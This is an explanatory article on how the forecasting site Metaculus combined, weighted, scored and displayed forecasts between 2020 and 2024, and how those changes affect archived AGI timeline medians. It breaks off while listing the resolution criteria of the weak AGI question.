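# How Metaculus combined and displayed forecasts, 2020 to 2024, and how to read its archived AI timeline medians

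## How forecasts are entered and displayed on Metaculus

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform where members of the public enter probabilities for future events, and the site combines these into aggregate forecasts. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it. By the end of 2022 it had collected more than a million predictions on over 7,000 questions, according to chief executive Dempsey's annual letter, *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*. Metaculus collects probabilities directly, so it needs a rule for combining them, unlike a prediction market, where people trade shares and the price serves as the forecast.

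Some of Metaculus's most quoted forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. For years, writers have copied the site's median forecast for AGI's arrival into posts, charts and datasets. Metaculus changed its pages, rules and software several times between 2020 and the end of 2024, so a median copied in one year may not mean the same as one copied in another.

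### Questions, medians and quartiles

A binary question resolves Yes or No, and a forecaster answers it with one probability. An example from the Metaculus FAQ is whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021 (it did not). A continuous question resolves to a number or a date, and a forecaster answers it with a probability distribution. One example is when the World Health Organization would next declare an international health emergency, which it did on 23 July 2022. The AGI questions that people quote for a median year are also continuous.

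To forecast a date, a person moves sliders beneath a graph until the curve matches their belief. The curve is a probability density, so the area under it between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. The basic shape is a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell with slightly heavy tails. A forecaster can combine up to five of these with different weights, for instance to put one peak early and another late.

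The same forecast also has a cumulative view, which shows F(t), the probability that the event happens by date t. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile are the dates at which F reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. The median is usually not at the peak of the density curve. A curve with a single hump and a long right tail typically peaks before its median, so anyone reading the median from a screenshot should use the marked line rather than the peak.

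Each end of a continuous question's scale has either a closed or an open bound. Forecasters can put some of their probability beyond an open bound but not beyond a closed one, and the question can also resolve beyond an open bound. For example, a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as later than 29 March 2022, the last date on its scale.

Open bounds matter a good deal for AGI dates. On a scale from 2020 to 2100 with an open upper end, a forecast might have F(2035) = 25%, F(2055) = 50% and F(2100) = 70%, with the remaining 30% beyond 2100. The median is 2055, but the upper quartile can only be reported as "after 2100" because F doesn't reach 75% on the scale. The median has a date as long as less than half of the probability lies past the end of the scale, and the upper quartile has one as long as less than a quarter does. Metaculus can't work out the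 missing date because, according to its *Scores FAQ*, it neither defines nor collects the shape of the curve outside the range, so the 30% could stand for 2101 or for 2500.

Between 2020 and 2024, Metaculus published two aggregates of these forecasts. The main one, the Community Prediction, uses only each person's latest forecast and gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. The Metaculus Prediction also adjusted and weighted each person's forecast based on their past performance. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024 and now shows it only in the Aggregation Explorer, a tool that displays a question's history under different aggregation methods.

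The headline number for a continuous question is the median of the aggregate distribution, a choice not everyone likes. *Metaculus and medians*, a 2022 blog post, describes a question page on monkeypox infections with three dashed lines, the middle one at about 248,000. The blogger calculated a mean of 1.7 million from the same curve, or 4.7 million when the tail was followed out to the 99th percentile. The mean is arguably more useful for epidemic planning. For dates, the blogger agreed with a commenter that the median is better. The mean can't be calculated for a date question with an open bound, because the distribution of the probability beyond the bound is unknown.

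The site prompted people for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and the blogger also suspected that they thought hard about those and very little about the tails. If this holds for date questions too, the share of probability beyond the last date on an AGI question deserves less trust than the median.

### The 2020 update log

Anthony, in *Platform update thread*, kept a dated list of changes to the site through 2020. Much of it concerns search, reminders and comment moderation. These are the entries that bear on a published forecast:

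| Date | Change | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Before 21 December 2019 | Community Prediction invisible for the first 48 hours or 10 predictions, whichever came first | Display |
| 24 February 2020 | Choice between the density and cumulative views | Display |
| 15 March 2020 | Community Prediction invisible until 10 different users had forecast | Display |
| 15 March 2020 | Widgets for embedding questions on other websites | Display |
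| 20 April 2020 | Metaculus Prediction in the widgets, where available | Display, and which aggregate readers saw |
| 22 April 2020 | Continuous forecasts up to three times narrower | Forecasters' inputs, and through them the aggregate |
| 22 April 2020 | Fixes for figures that disagreed across the site | Display, as far as the entry goes |
| 14 August 2020 | Menu for changing a widget's appearance | Display |
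| 5 November 2020 | Larger sliders for continuous forecasts | Display |

The hiding rule exists because later forecasters may anchor on the first few forecasts if they can see them. Under the older rule, one person could reveal the Community Prediction to everybody by entering ten predictions. The March 2020 rule prevented this. Anthony did not mention the 48-hour limit in the March entry, so it is unclear whether that limit remained. Neither version changed how the Community Prediction was calculated. The rule could affect the aggregate only indirectly, by making the first forecasts more independent of one another, and that effect fades on a question that hundreds of people later join.

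Before Metaculus introduced narrower curves on 22 April 2020, forecasters who were very sure of a date had to spread their probability wider than they believed it should be. Anthony invited these forecasters to update their predictions, and the aggregate could change only as they did so.

Suppose an aggregate is the plain average of two forecasters' curves. One is a logistic curve centred on 2050 with a scale of 10 years. The other forecaster is certain of 2030 and draws the narrowest curve the site allows, with scale s. The median m of the average then satisfies (m − 2030)/s = (2050 − m)/10. If s is 1.7 years, the median is about 2032.9. If s is cut to a third of that, the median falls to about 2031.1, nearly two years earlier, even though neither forecaster has changed their central date.

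That example is deliberately extreme. It gives the confident forecaster half the weight, and its values of s come from a rough calculation of where the limit lay. In figures from November 2023, Metaculus put the maximum density of a curve at about 35, on a scale where a flat curve has a density of 1. On an evenly spaced 80-year range, a logistic curve at that ceiling has its middle half inside about 15 months. If the ceiling was the same in April 2020, the older limit on the width of the middle half was a little under four years. People whose uncertainty about AGI spans decades would never have reached that limit. The change probably affected short-range questions about the pandemic and had almost no effect on AGI medians.

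The repairs made on the same day are harder to assess. On some continuous questions, the Metaculus Prediction in the graph had not matched the one in the text. In some cases, the Community Prediction in the site's track record had also differed from the one on the question page. Anthony did not record which figures had been right or how many questions were affected. But the Metaculus Prediction had covered continuous questions only since 5 April, and the track record only since 1 April, so the known mismatches do not affect median dates copied from question pages before April 2020.

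Widgets did not affect the calculation, but they embed a live question, so a working widget in a 2020 article shows whatever the site serves today. The number the author saw survives only if the author also typed it out or took a screenshot. Even a screenshot can be ambiguous. Users could click the predicted percentage to switch between the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, according to an undated feature list that Metaculus hosts, apparently from shortly after the November 2020 update, so two people viewing the same page at the same time could have copied different numbers.

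### What the record holds for 2021 to 2023

Anthony's log ends on 5 November 2020, and no comparable list covers the next three years. For that period there are only scattered announcements, most of them about something other than display.

Metaculus (2022) explained that it had created a tournament scoring system in April 2021 and that in November it had added a hidden period, during which forecasters could not see the community median. It made the change because a simple bot that copied the median on every question would have finished first in one tournament and won around 15% of the prize money. Hiding the median for the first 20% to 30% of each question's life would have put even a cleverer version of the bot in the bottom half. By November 2023, most questions on the site hid the median for two or three days by default, and some tournament questions hid it for weeks. Metaculus therefore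 replaced the ten-user threshold with a time-based one at some point after March 2020, but the exact date is undocumented.

Dempsey reported that Metaculus rewrote nearly its entire application during 2022, and the company rewrote the site again in 2024. Dempsey did not discuss in the letter whether the 2022 rewrite changed any displayed figures, but did mention two new display features: question groups, which put related questions on one page, and fan graphs, which plot the group's forecasts as a series. When Metaculus adds an existing question to a group, the group page replaces the original page and the comments move to it. An old link may therefore open a page that looks quite different from the one the person citing it saw.

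Metaculus announced changes more often in 2023. In February it added a button for reaffirming an unchanged forecast (christian, *christian's Quick takes*). By late March it had added new sorting tools, including "Movers", which ranks questions by how far the Community Prediction has shifted over the past week. Movers is a display feature, but it plausibly draws more forecasters to questions whose predictions are already shifting. On 20 December Metaculus announced multiple choice questions (Tom_Metaculus, 2023, *Now You Can Create Multiple Choice Questions*), a separate question type that did not change how date questions worked.

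The most awkward gap in the record is when withdrawal began, because withdrawal determines whose forecasts count. In April 2022, Metaculus said it still planned to let forecasters withdraw from questions. Its current FAQ describes both manual and automatic withdrawal but gives no start date for either. By default, automatic withdrawal removes a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. Withdrawals don't change the Community Prediction for earlier days, but medians from before and after the feature was introduced may be based on rather different sets of people.

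### The new scores of November 2023

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced its old points with two new scores and introduced leaderboards and medals based on them. Both scores use the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability (or, on a continuous question, the density) that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Baseline score compares this with a chance forecast of 50% on a binary question or a flat curve on a continuous one. A forecast of 80% gets a Baseline score of +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No. The Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. Peer scores therefore average zero on every question.

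The Community Prediction combines forecasts without using points or scores. The old points and the new scores are both "proper", meaning forecasters maximise their expected score by entering what they believe. The change from points to scores therefore gave nobody a reason to enter an earlier or later date for AGI than they expected.

The new scoring system introduced in 2023 changed the reward for taking part. The Baseline leaderboard adds up scores, which rewards people for forecasting on as many questions as possible. The Peer leaderboard averages them, which suits people who research a few questions closely. Anyone with fewer than 40 questions gets zeros for the missing ones, so that a few lucky forecasts can't put someone at the top. Metaculus presented the two leaderboards as recognising different kinds of forecaster. It published its reasoning on 20 November in *Scores and medals*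 (Sylvain, 2023). Most people had scored below zero on the older Relative score, which measured them against the Community Prediction, and Metaculus wrote that many found this demoralising enough to put them off tournaments. It also defended averaging scores over time, which rewards people for updating whenever news arrives. That practice was older than the 2023 change, so it cannot explain a break in that year.

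Changes in who participates can change an aggregate even when the formula stays the same. Suppose three people forecast 30%, 55% and 90%, and the site publishes their unweighted median, 55%. A fourth person copies that median to earn easy points, which leaves it at 55%. The person who originally forecast 55% then reads some news and moves to 80%. The median rises to only 67.5%, whereas it would have risen to 80% without the copier. The aggregate therefore responds to news more slowly under a scoring system that attracts copiers and more quickly under one that rewards fresh research.

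How much this affected the AGI questions is undocumented. The effect may have been small, because forecasters receive their scores only when a question resolves, and a question with a median decades away offers very little to someone trying to win this year's medals.

Before the reform, Relative scores measured forecasters against the Community Prediction, so any improvement to the Community Prediction would have lowered those scores. Metaculus had held back from upgrades partly for that reason. The switch to Peer scores removed this link. Metaculus did not change its aggregation method in November 2023, but said it would now have "more freedom to change our aggregation methods in the future."

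## How the Community Prediction weights recent forecasts

The aggregation method that Metaculus left alone in November 2023 ranks forecasts by the order in which people made them. Metaculus designed it to respond to big changes in opinion but not much to outliers. It works like this:

1. Keep each person's latest forecast and drop their earlier ones.
2. Number the remaining forecasts from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest).
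3. Give forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
4. Combine the weighted forecasts into one.

By default, the site leaves bots out of this calculation.

On a question with 298 standing forecasts (those not replaced or withdrawn by their owners), the newest has a weight of e^17.26, or about 31 million. The weights total about 1.04 billion, so the newest forecast carries 3% of the total. The newest 18 carry about 43%, and the newest 23 carry just over half. The oldest 149, half of all the forecasts, together carry less than 0.5%.

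Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with N forecasters, about √N of them need to forecast or update to change the Community Prediction substantially. This follows from the formula, because going √N places back from the newest forecast lowers √n by about 0.5, which cuts the weight to roughly 61% of the newest forecast's. The newest √N forecasts therefore hold around 40% of the weight on any question with a reasonably large number of forecasters. Holding a majority of the weight takes about a third more forecasts than that, or 13 on a question with 100 forecasters and about 42 on one with 1,000. Old forecasts still matter on questions with very few forecasters. With nine, the newest forecast has 22% of the weight and the oldest has 3%.

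### Order, not elapsed time

The Community Prediction weights forecasts by their order, not their dates, as a Metaculus employee explained in *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*. Metaculus has called this a "time-weighted median", which is a little loose. The newest of 298 forecasts gets 3% of the total weight whether it is an hour old or three years old. If nobody forecasts on a question for three years, its Community Prediction does not change.

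On a busy question, a forecast loses weight quickly. Suppose the newest of those 298 forecasts dates from Monday, and on Tuesday 60 people who forecast long ago update theirs. Monday's forecast drops to number 238, and its share falls from 3% to about 0.5% in a day. A median copied from an AGI question during a burst of news therefore mostly reflects the few dozen people who reacted to the news. Big moves like the 2022 jump in the AGI median also happen more easily under this rule than with an unweighted median.

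The size of the effect varies by question. *Advanced*, a guide to the MetaculR software package for analysing Metaculus data, includes an example of a binary question with a Community Prediction of 72%. Without recency weighting, the median of the same forecasts is 78%, according to the definitions in the MetaculR documentation. Recent forecasters were evidently less confident of a Yes than earlier ones.

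### Medians and mixtures

On a binary question, the Community Prediction is a weighted median. The site sorts the probabilities from lowest to highest, adds up their weights until it reaches half of the total, and publishes the probability at that point.

Continuous questions need another step, because each forecast is a whole curve. Simon M, a forum commenter who analysed Metaculus data in about 2021, quoted the site's description of the rule, which weighted the individual forecasts by e^√n and combined them "to form a weighted community distribution function." The result is a weighted average of everybody's curves, called a mixture, and the headline date is its median. This fits the monkeypox page in *Metaculus and medians*, where the published 248,000 was the median of the aggregate curve.

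The Community Prediction can be 2050 without half of the forecasters having medians before 2050, though people often assume otherwise. An example with three invented forecasters shows why. To keep the arithmetic simple, each spreads their probability evenly over a range of years, which the real sliders don't quite allow.

| Forecaster | Range | Own median |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 to 2032 | 2030 |
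| Ben | 2030 to 2070 | 2050 |
| Chloe | 2040 to 2100 | 2070 |

The median of their medians is 2050, but the median of the equally weighted mixture is 2046. Ana gives a 100% probability of arrival by 2046, Ben 40% and Chloe 10%, for an average of 50%. The mixture's median is earlier because Ana is certain of an early date and Ben and Chloe both consider one possible.

With three forecasts, recency weighting gives the oldest about 22% of the weight, the middle one 33% and the newest 45%. The mixture's median is about 2053 if Ana forecast first and Chloe last, but about 2036 if the order is reversed. The published date can therefore differ by about 17 years even though the three forecasts are the same. The weighted median of their individual medians is 2050 in both cases. With hundreds of forecasters, the order still matters, but the swings are much smaller.

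A mixture still limits how far extreme forecasts can move the median. Suppose a newcomer with 3% of the weight puts all of their probability later than the current median. The new median is then the date that used to be the 51.5th percentile, whether the newcomer chose 2100 or 2500. The upper quartile and the share of probability beyond the end of the scale are more sensitive, because all of that 3% goes into the tail.

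### Whether the rule changed between 2020 and 2024

No Metaculus announcement or log documents a change to the weighting in these years. Anthony recorded none in the 2020 log. Simon M quoted e^√n from the site's explanation in about 2021. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, which announced a button added in February 2023, mentions that both aggregates give more weight to recent forecasts. The current FAQ still describes the numbering from oldest to newest and the √N rule of thumb.

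The rule of thumb is good but not conclusive evidence that Metaculus kept the formula. Any formula whose weights fade over roughly √N places would support the same advice, so Metaculus could have changed the details without rewriting the rule of thumb. A steeper formula, such as one that always gave half the weight to the newest ten forecasts, would contradict it.

The start date of the weighting is undocumented. It was in place by the time of Simon M's analysis, and Metaculus probably did not introduce it during 2020, because Anthony's log records much smaller changes but not this one. A writer who quotes a median from 2020 can reasonably assume that recency weighting applied to it, but should call this an assumption.

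### Does the weighting make forecasts more accurate?

Simon M tested several ways of pooling forecasts on 847 resolved binary questions, with and without the recency weights. The median question had 78 forecasters. These are the average Brier scores, which measure the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better:

| Pooling method | With recency weights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.114 | 0.128 |
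| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.138 |

A geometric mean multiplies N numbers together and takes the Nth root, and odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability. Metaculus used the weighted median in the third row. Recency weighting improved every method by 0.013 to 0.016, while the best and worst methods within either column differ by 0.010 or less. Simon M concluded that the choice of weights matters much more than the choice of average. Weighting by past performance looked even better. The geometric mean of probabilities, in the top row, probably did well partly because it pulls forecasts towards No, and Metaculus forecasters were overestimating the chance of Yes.

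The test favoured recency weighting because Simon M's code took a single aggregate for each question, apparently the last one on record, when the early forecasts had had the most time to go out of date. The forum post *exploring metaculus community predictions* used a Brier score averaged over the whole time a question was open, which is the expected score at a randomly chosen moment. Comparing the weighted and unweighted medians by that average score would be a fairer test for someone who copies a number halfway through the time a question is open.

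Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) argue in *Kairosis* against smooth discounting of any kind, because news arrives in bursts and opinion therefore holds steady for a while and then shifts. If something important happens on a question with 298 forecasters and ten of them update, the e^√n rule gives those ten about 27% of the weight and leaves the other 73% with people who haven't reacted.

Their method estimates where in the sequence of forecasts the latest real shift happened. It starts by assuming a one-in-ten chance of a shift between each forecast and the next. It then sorts the forecasts into five equal bands of probability and compares the mix of bands before and after each possible shift. A possible shift becomes more plausible if the two mixes differ and if the later forecasts agree with one another. Each forecast's weight is the probability that the latest shift came before it, and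 the aggregate is the weighted median.

Hassoun and colleagues illustrate this with a question on whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019. Forecasts rose in a flurry in early August 2017. By 10 October, the method weighted forecasts made after the flurry at 0.8 to 1.0 and earlier ones at less than 0.25.

The comparison covered 650 Metaculus questions, at an early, a middle and a late point in each. Kairosis had an average Brier score of 0.137 (lower is better). The unweighted median and the median of the most recent 20% of forecasts both scored 0.143. An exponentially weighted median, which discounts older forecasts gradually, came last with 0.151. It did worse than the unweighted median, which is hard to reconcile with Simon M's results.

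Part of the explanation may be that the exponential rule was very steep. It gives more than half the weight to the newest seven forecasts, however many there are. The questions averaged 893 forecasts, and with that many standing forecasts the e^√n rule would spread half the weight over about the newest 40. But steepness may not fully explain the result, because Hassoun and colleagues found that the exact decay rate made little difference unless it was extremely fast. They also couldn't tell which forecasts came from the same person, so they counted old forecasts that Metaculus would have dropped. Their result therefore gives more reason to doubt steep, smooth discounting than to doubt the Community Prediction, which they didn't test.

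Neither test provides much evidence about forecasts of AGI dates, because both mainly used binary questions with known answers. The exception was a preliminary trial by Hassoun and colleagues on single-number forecasts for continuous questions, where Kairosis also won, but by a smaller margin. A method that tracks the crowd faster is also quicker to follow it in the wrong direction, and the crowd was moving that way on several of Hassoun and colleagues' binary questions.

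### Reaffirming and withdrawing forecasts

Weighting by order can't distinguish a forecast that somebody has abandoned from one they still believe. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* gives the example of ten excellent forecasters who meet for one afternoon. They might beat a crowd of 200 that day, but over two years the crowd may do better simply because some of its members keep updating.

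The reaffirm button resubmits a forecaster's existing forecast as a new one, which makes it the most recent in the order. On a question group, one click reaffirms all of the person's forecasts in the group. Metaculus said that reaffirming would not affect individual scores but should make the aggregates more accurate.

Reaffirming can move the published median even when nobody has changed their mind. If the person with the oldest of 298 forecasts clicks the button to reaffirm it, their share of the weight rises from almost nothing to 3%. If 18 long-absent forecasters with late AGI dates all reaffirm, their combined share rises to 43% and the median moves later. This shift is arguably right, since they have just confirmed their views, but a reader comparing the medians from before and after could mistake it for a change of opinion.

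Withdrawal takes a forecast out of the aggregate from that moment on. Metaculus illustrates it with a five-day question on which Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar, who joins on day two, 20%. The Community Prediction is 60% on days two and three. Bailey withdraws at the end of day three, and it becomes 50% on day four. (The example leaves out recency weighting. With it, Cedar's newer forecast would outweigh Alex's, and the weighted median on day four would be 20%.)

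In February 2020, Anthony mentioned that forecasters could remove all their predictions on a question by "anti-predicting", and that doing so would now also remove the question from their track record. Whether it changed the Community Prediction for past dates is undocumented.

On a large question, withdrawing old forecasts makes the aggregate more responsive to the newest ones, even if the old forecasts had almost no weight. In a set of 298 forecasts, the oldest 149 together have under half a percent of the weight. If all 149 were withdrawn, the remaining forecasts would be renumbered 1 to 149. The formula's weights rise more steeply with recency when there are fewer forecasts, so the share of the newest 18 would increase from 43% to 56%.

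Metaculus later added automatic withdrawal, which removes a forecast if the user doesn't renew it within a set time. The default is 10% of the question's lifetime, and users can change it in their settings. The site emails users before a forecast lapses, and those who let it lapse stop earning score on the question until they forecast again.

The limit is a percentage of the question's lifetime, which matters for AGI questions because they can stay open for decades. Under the default setting of 10%, a forecast lapses after about five weeks on a question that stays open for a year. If a question opened in 2020 and closes in 2100, a forecast from 2020 would stand until 2028.

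## The Metaculus Prediction and its retirement in 2024

The Community Prediction does not account for forecasters' skill. A first-time user who forecasts today gets slightly more weight than someone with years of excellent results who forecast yesterday. In June 2017, Metaculus launched a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, to use forecasters' track records.

### How it worked

Metaculus never published the full method. In its FAQ, Metaculus describes "a sophisticated model to calibrate and weight each user". An employee added some detail in *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*. Between them, these accounts give three operations, though not the order in which the site carried them out:

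1. Adjust each person's forecast for their past calibration.
2. Give more weight to people with better track records.
3. Push the combined forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising.

In the first step, for example, if events that someone gave a 90% chance have happened only 75% of the time, a calibrating model would adjust that person's next 90% forecast to something closer to 75%.

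The weights for past performance came from an internal reputation score. (Recent forecasts also counted for more, according to Metaculus's announcement of the reaffirm button.) Everyone's reputation started at −0.5. Each time a question resolved, the site compared the points each person had earned on it with what others had earned, and a person's reputation was roughly the average of these comparisons over time. People who joined a question late usually earned few points on it, so a late but accurate forecast could lower their reputation, as the employee acknowledged. The score therefore partly measured how early and how often people took part.

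Extremising is easiest to follow with odds. A 70% forecast means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising that to the power of 1.5 gives 3.56, which converts back to 78%. By the same rule 30% becomes 22%, and 50% stays where it is. (A forum user tried the value 1.5 on Metaculus data. The value that Metaculus used is unknown.)

The usual argument for extremising is that forecasters have different evidence. If ten people each have a separate reason to say 70%, someone who knew all ten reasons would put the probability higher. Simon M objected that extremising makes less sense when forecasters can see one another's forecasts, because each forecast then already reflects some of the others' evidence. Metaculus forecasters can usually see the aggregate.

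There is no documentation of how any of this worked for dates. If Metaculus had applied the same rule to the cumulative curve F(t), the median date would not have moved, because the rule leaves 50% unchanged. The quartiles would have moved inwards, to what had been the 32nd and 68th percentiles. Weighting people by reputation, however, can move the median a long way if those with the best records expect AGI earlier or later than everyone else.

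The employee called the algorithm proprietary. The missing details include the formula that turned reputation into weight, the calibration adjustment and the strength of the extremising. When a forum user asked how Metaculus calculated the aggregate, a staff member recommended *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (Aguirre, 2021), but that primer explains how the site scored forecasts rather than how it combined them.

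Metaculus Predictions from different years may also come from somewhat different algorithms. In April 2020 Anthony promised to improve both the binary and the continuous versions "in coming weeks", but the 2020 log has no later entry about an improvement.

### Who could see it

The Metaculus Prediction covered only binary questions for its first three years, until Metaculus extended it to continuous questions on 5 April 2020. Anthony described the new version as fairly simple and not much better than the community aggregate. Users could see the Metaculus Prediction on closed questions. For resolved questions, the site's track record also showed a "postdiction", the forecast that the current algorithm would have made.

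Some users could also see the Metaculus Prediction on open questions. They had to reach a certain level on the site and then spend tachyons, its internal currency, to unlock the figure for each question. A staff member explained this rule to someone who had asked about a question on global catastrophes before 2100, so it evidently applied to open questions. The staff member also offered to send the figure privately. The number of tachyons required, the dates when this system was in force and whether it extended to date questions are undocumented.

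A casual visitor to an open AGI question therefore probably saw only the Community Prediction. Anyone who quoted the Metaculus Prediction had either unlocked it or got it from someone who had.

### Did it beat the Community Prediction?

The figures most favorable to the Metaculus Prediction came from a forum writer, who claimed that from 2015 to 2021 it outperformed the community median by 24% on binary questions and 9% on continuous ones. Simon M replied that no way of dividing the data gave a figure close to 24%.

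They were scoring different things. The writer had used postdictions. The 24% comes from 885 binary questions, on which the postdictions had an average log score of 0.519, against 0.419 for the community (higher is better). On 537 continuous questions, the postdictions scored 2.43 and the community 2.25, a difference of 8%, close to the 9% in the original claim.

Postdictions make the algorithm look more accurate than it was at the time, because they use data from all other questions, including those that resolved later. A postdiction for a 2016 question, for example, can take into account who forecast well in 2020. The 24% figure is also hard to interpret, because adding 1 to both binary scores would cut it to 7% without changing the gap between the scores.

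Simon M measured the forecasts that the site credited to the Metaculus Prediction, mainly using Brier scores, where lower is better. Vasco Grilo later took the same kind of figures from the site's track record page for *exploring metaculus community predictions*. The table shows their figures beside those in Metaculus's FAQ.

| Source | Questions | When scored | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction |
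|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon M | All | At resolution | 0.116 | 0.121 |
| Simon M | All | Whole time open | 0.146 | 0.153 |
| Simon M | From July 2018 | At resolution | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| Simon M | From July 2018 | Whole time open | 0.156 | 0.147 |
| Metaculus | Resolved in 2021 | Not stated | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| Vasco Grilo | All | Whole time open | 0.122 | 0.127 |

The gaps are small. A forecaster who always gave 67.1% to the outcome that happened would have a Brier score of 0.108, and one who always gave 67.3% would score 0.107.

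The Metaculus Prediction scored slightly better than the Community Prediction over the whole record, but from July 2018 the Community Prediction scored better on every measure that Simon M tried for binary questions. Simon M preferred the later period because the Metaculus Prediction's algorithm didn't exist before June 2017, so any scores it has for earlier questions are reconstructions.

Extremising, which pushes forecasts away from 50%, may explain why the lead disappeared. It helps when forecasters are underconfident, but makes the aggregate overconfident if they have already corrected themselves. Before 2020, Metaculus forecasters were underconfident by 22% on the site's own measure. Simon M put the figure at 4% for 2020 onwards. Outsiders couldn't test this explanation without the algorithm.

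The time of scoring affects the size of the numbers even more. Scores taken at resolution look better because forecasters have most of the news by then. For questions resolved by 13 March 2023, the Community Prediction scored 0.092 at resolution and 0.126 on the other basis. That difference of 0.034 is about seven times the gap between the two aggregates in Grilo's figures. The aggregates can therefore be compared only if both are scored on the same basis, and a score quoted without its basis, as in the FAQ, can't be compared with any other.

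The employee's analysis in *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* is more favorable to the Metaculus Prediction. Across 1,033 binary questions with at least 50 forecasters each, the Metaculus Prediction mostly beat the Community Prediction, though perhaps by less on questions with more forecasters. The employee noted that newer questions tend to attract more forecasters. The smaller advantage could therefore reflect the decline over time that Simon M found.

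That analysis also tested a simpler way to use track records, keeping only the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best reputations on each question. These small groups almost always did worse than the full Community Prediction. Removing the forecasters with the *worst* reputations also made the Community Prediction slightly worse, which surprised the employee. One theory in the post is that the Metaculus Prediction did well because it gave better forecasters more weight without throwing away what everyone else knew. A commenter suggested that the small groups may have done poorly because the best forecasters had updated less recently than the crowd.

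The results on continuous questions are more relevant to AGI dates, and there the Metaculus Prediction did consistently lead the community. On questions from July 2018, its average log score at resolution was 2.35, against 2.28 for the community. The 0.07 gap means it typically put 5% to 7% more probability density on the true value, depending on the base of the logarithm. Some of this lead may also be retrospective, because the continuous version only went live in April 2020.

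Grilo reported by far the largest gap between the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction on questions about AI. Averaged over the whole time each question was open, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the artificial intelligence category, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168. This gap favors weighting by track record, but Grilo's dataset had only 33 AI questions with a Brier score, so luck on a few of them could account for much of it. They were also yes-or-no questions that had resolved by early 2023, so the scores are little evidence of whether the Metaculus Prediction gave a better median for an event decades away.

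### The rewrite and the retirement

On 5 June 2024 Metaculus announced that it would make its software open source in the third quarter. It released the code on 7 October. *Metaculus Is Open Source* (christian, 2024) explained that the company had completely rewritten the platform so that outside programmers could build on it more easily. *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source* (Sylvain, 2024) announced the new site to users the same day.

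Metaculus kept the Metaculus Prediction when it rewrote its site. Shortly before the launch, it was still telling programmers where to find the prediction in the new site's data. According to the FAQ, the Metaculus Prediction has been deprecated since November 2024, about a month after the new site opened, and people can view its estimates for each question only in the Aggregation Explorer.

Metaculus doesn't appear to have given a reason for retiring the Metaculus Prediction, and the FAQ doesn't include one. Metaculus (2025) reviewed the changes made between mid-2024 and early February 2025, including minor ones such as a "Changed my mind" button and automatic translation into Czech, but didn't mention the retirement.

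The closest thing to an explanation is a forum post about the company's plans by Chevalier, the Sylvain of the October announcement. Chevalier wrote that the rewrite had cut or simplified "some less-used features", and that Metaculus wanted a new aggregation method that was simple, legible, accurate and hard to manipulate. The Metaculus Prediction fits this account, because users had to pay to see it on open questions and it was neither simple nor legible, but Chevalier didn't name it. Chevalier also listed "giving more weight to better forecasters" among the strengths of the site's aggregation algorithms, so Metaculus had evidently not given up on using track records.

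There may also have been a technical reason, though this is a guess. The reputation scores depended on the old Metaculus points, which the company replaced in November 2023. Metaculus still computes those points but now calls them obsolete. It would have been hard to justify maintaining a second aggregate that depended on them for a gain of perhaps 0.001 in Brier score.

The FAQ is a poor guide to the change because Metaculus left older sentences in place. It still includes the present-tense statement that forecasters' track records "are incorporated into the Metaculus Prediction". The number on a question page today is the Community Prediction, which isn't weighted by skill, but a reader who finds that statement and misses the deprecation notice could easily conclude otherwise.

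Judging by posts from this period, manual withdrawal probably arrived between about October 2024 and the start of February 2025. Chevalier listed it as a plan when the rewritten site was nearly complete, and Metaculus was presenting it as new by early February 2025. The Metaculus Prediction was retired close to that time, so the two changes are easy to confuse when a chart shows a break around then.

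### New names in the data

Many people who track Metaculus medians download them through the site's API, the interface that lets programs request data directly. Before the rewritten site launched, christian, in *Updates to Metaculus API*, listed the changes that would break existing programs. These are the ones that matter for anyone working with aggregates:

| Old field | After the rewrite |
|---|---|
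| `community_prediction` | `recency_weighted`, under `question` > `aggregations` |
| `metaculus_prediction` | Also under `question` > `aggregations`; no new name listed |
| `recency_weighted_community_prediction_v2` | Removed |
| `unweighted_community_prediction_v2` | Removed |
| `number_of_forecasters` | `nr_forecasters` |
| `prediction_count` | `forecasts_count` |
| `cp_reveal_time` | Removed |

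The changes affected only requests for question data, so programs could submit forecasts as before, but those that read `community_prediction` needed new code. christian urged people who ran forecasting bots to test them before a competition that began on 8 October.

Metaculus had been weighting forecasts by recency for years before it introduced the new name. A column called `community_prediction` in a dataset from 2022 and one called `recency_weighted` in a dataset from 2025 hold the same aggregate. The "v2" in the removed fields suggests that an earlier version existed, but whether the second version changed the calculation or only the data format is undocumented.

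MetaculR used the old API to compare weighted and unweighted medians, and christian listed no replacement for the lost unweighted field. Researchers who saved complete API responses before October 2024 can still make that comparison for the dates they saved, but they can't recover the unweighted median from the headline median alone.

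## What the changes mean for archived AI timeline medians

Most AGI medians people quote from Metaculus come from one of two date questions. Writers often call either one "the Metaculus AGI forecast", and confusing the two can cause a larger error than any documented change to how the site combined forecasts.

### The weak question and the strict question

Anthony opened the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), on 18 January 2020. It closes on 1 January 2200, and its scale runs from March 2020 to the start of 2200 with both ends open. To resolve it, a single AI system must be able to:

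- pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge takes for a human's) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
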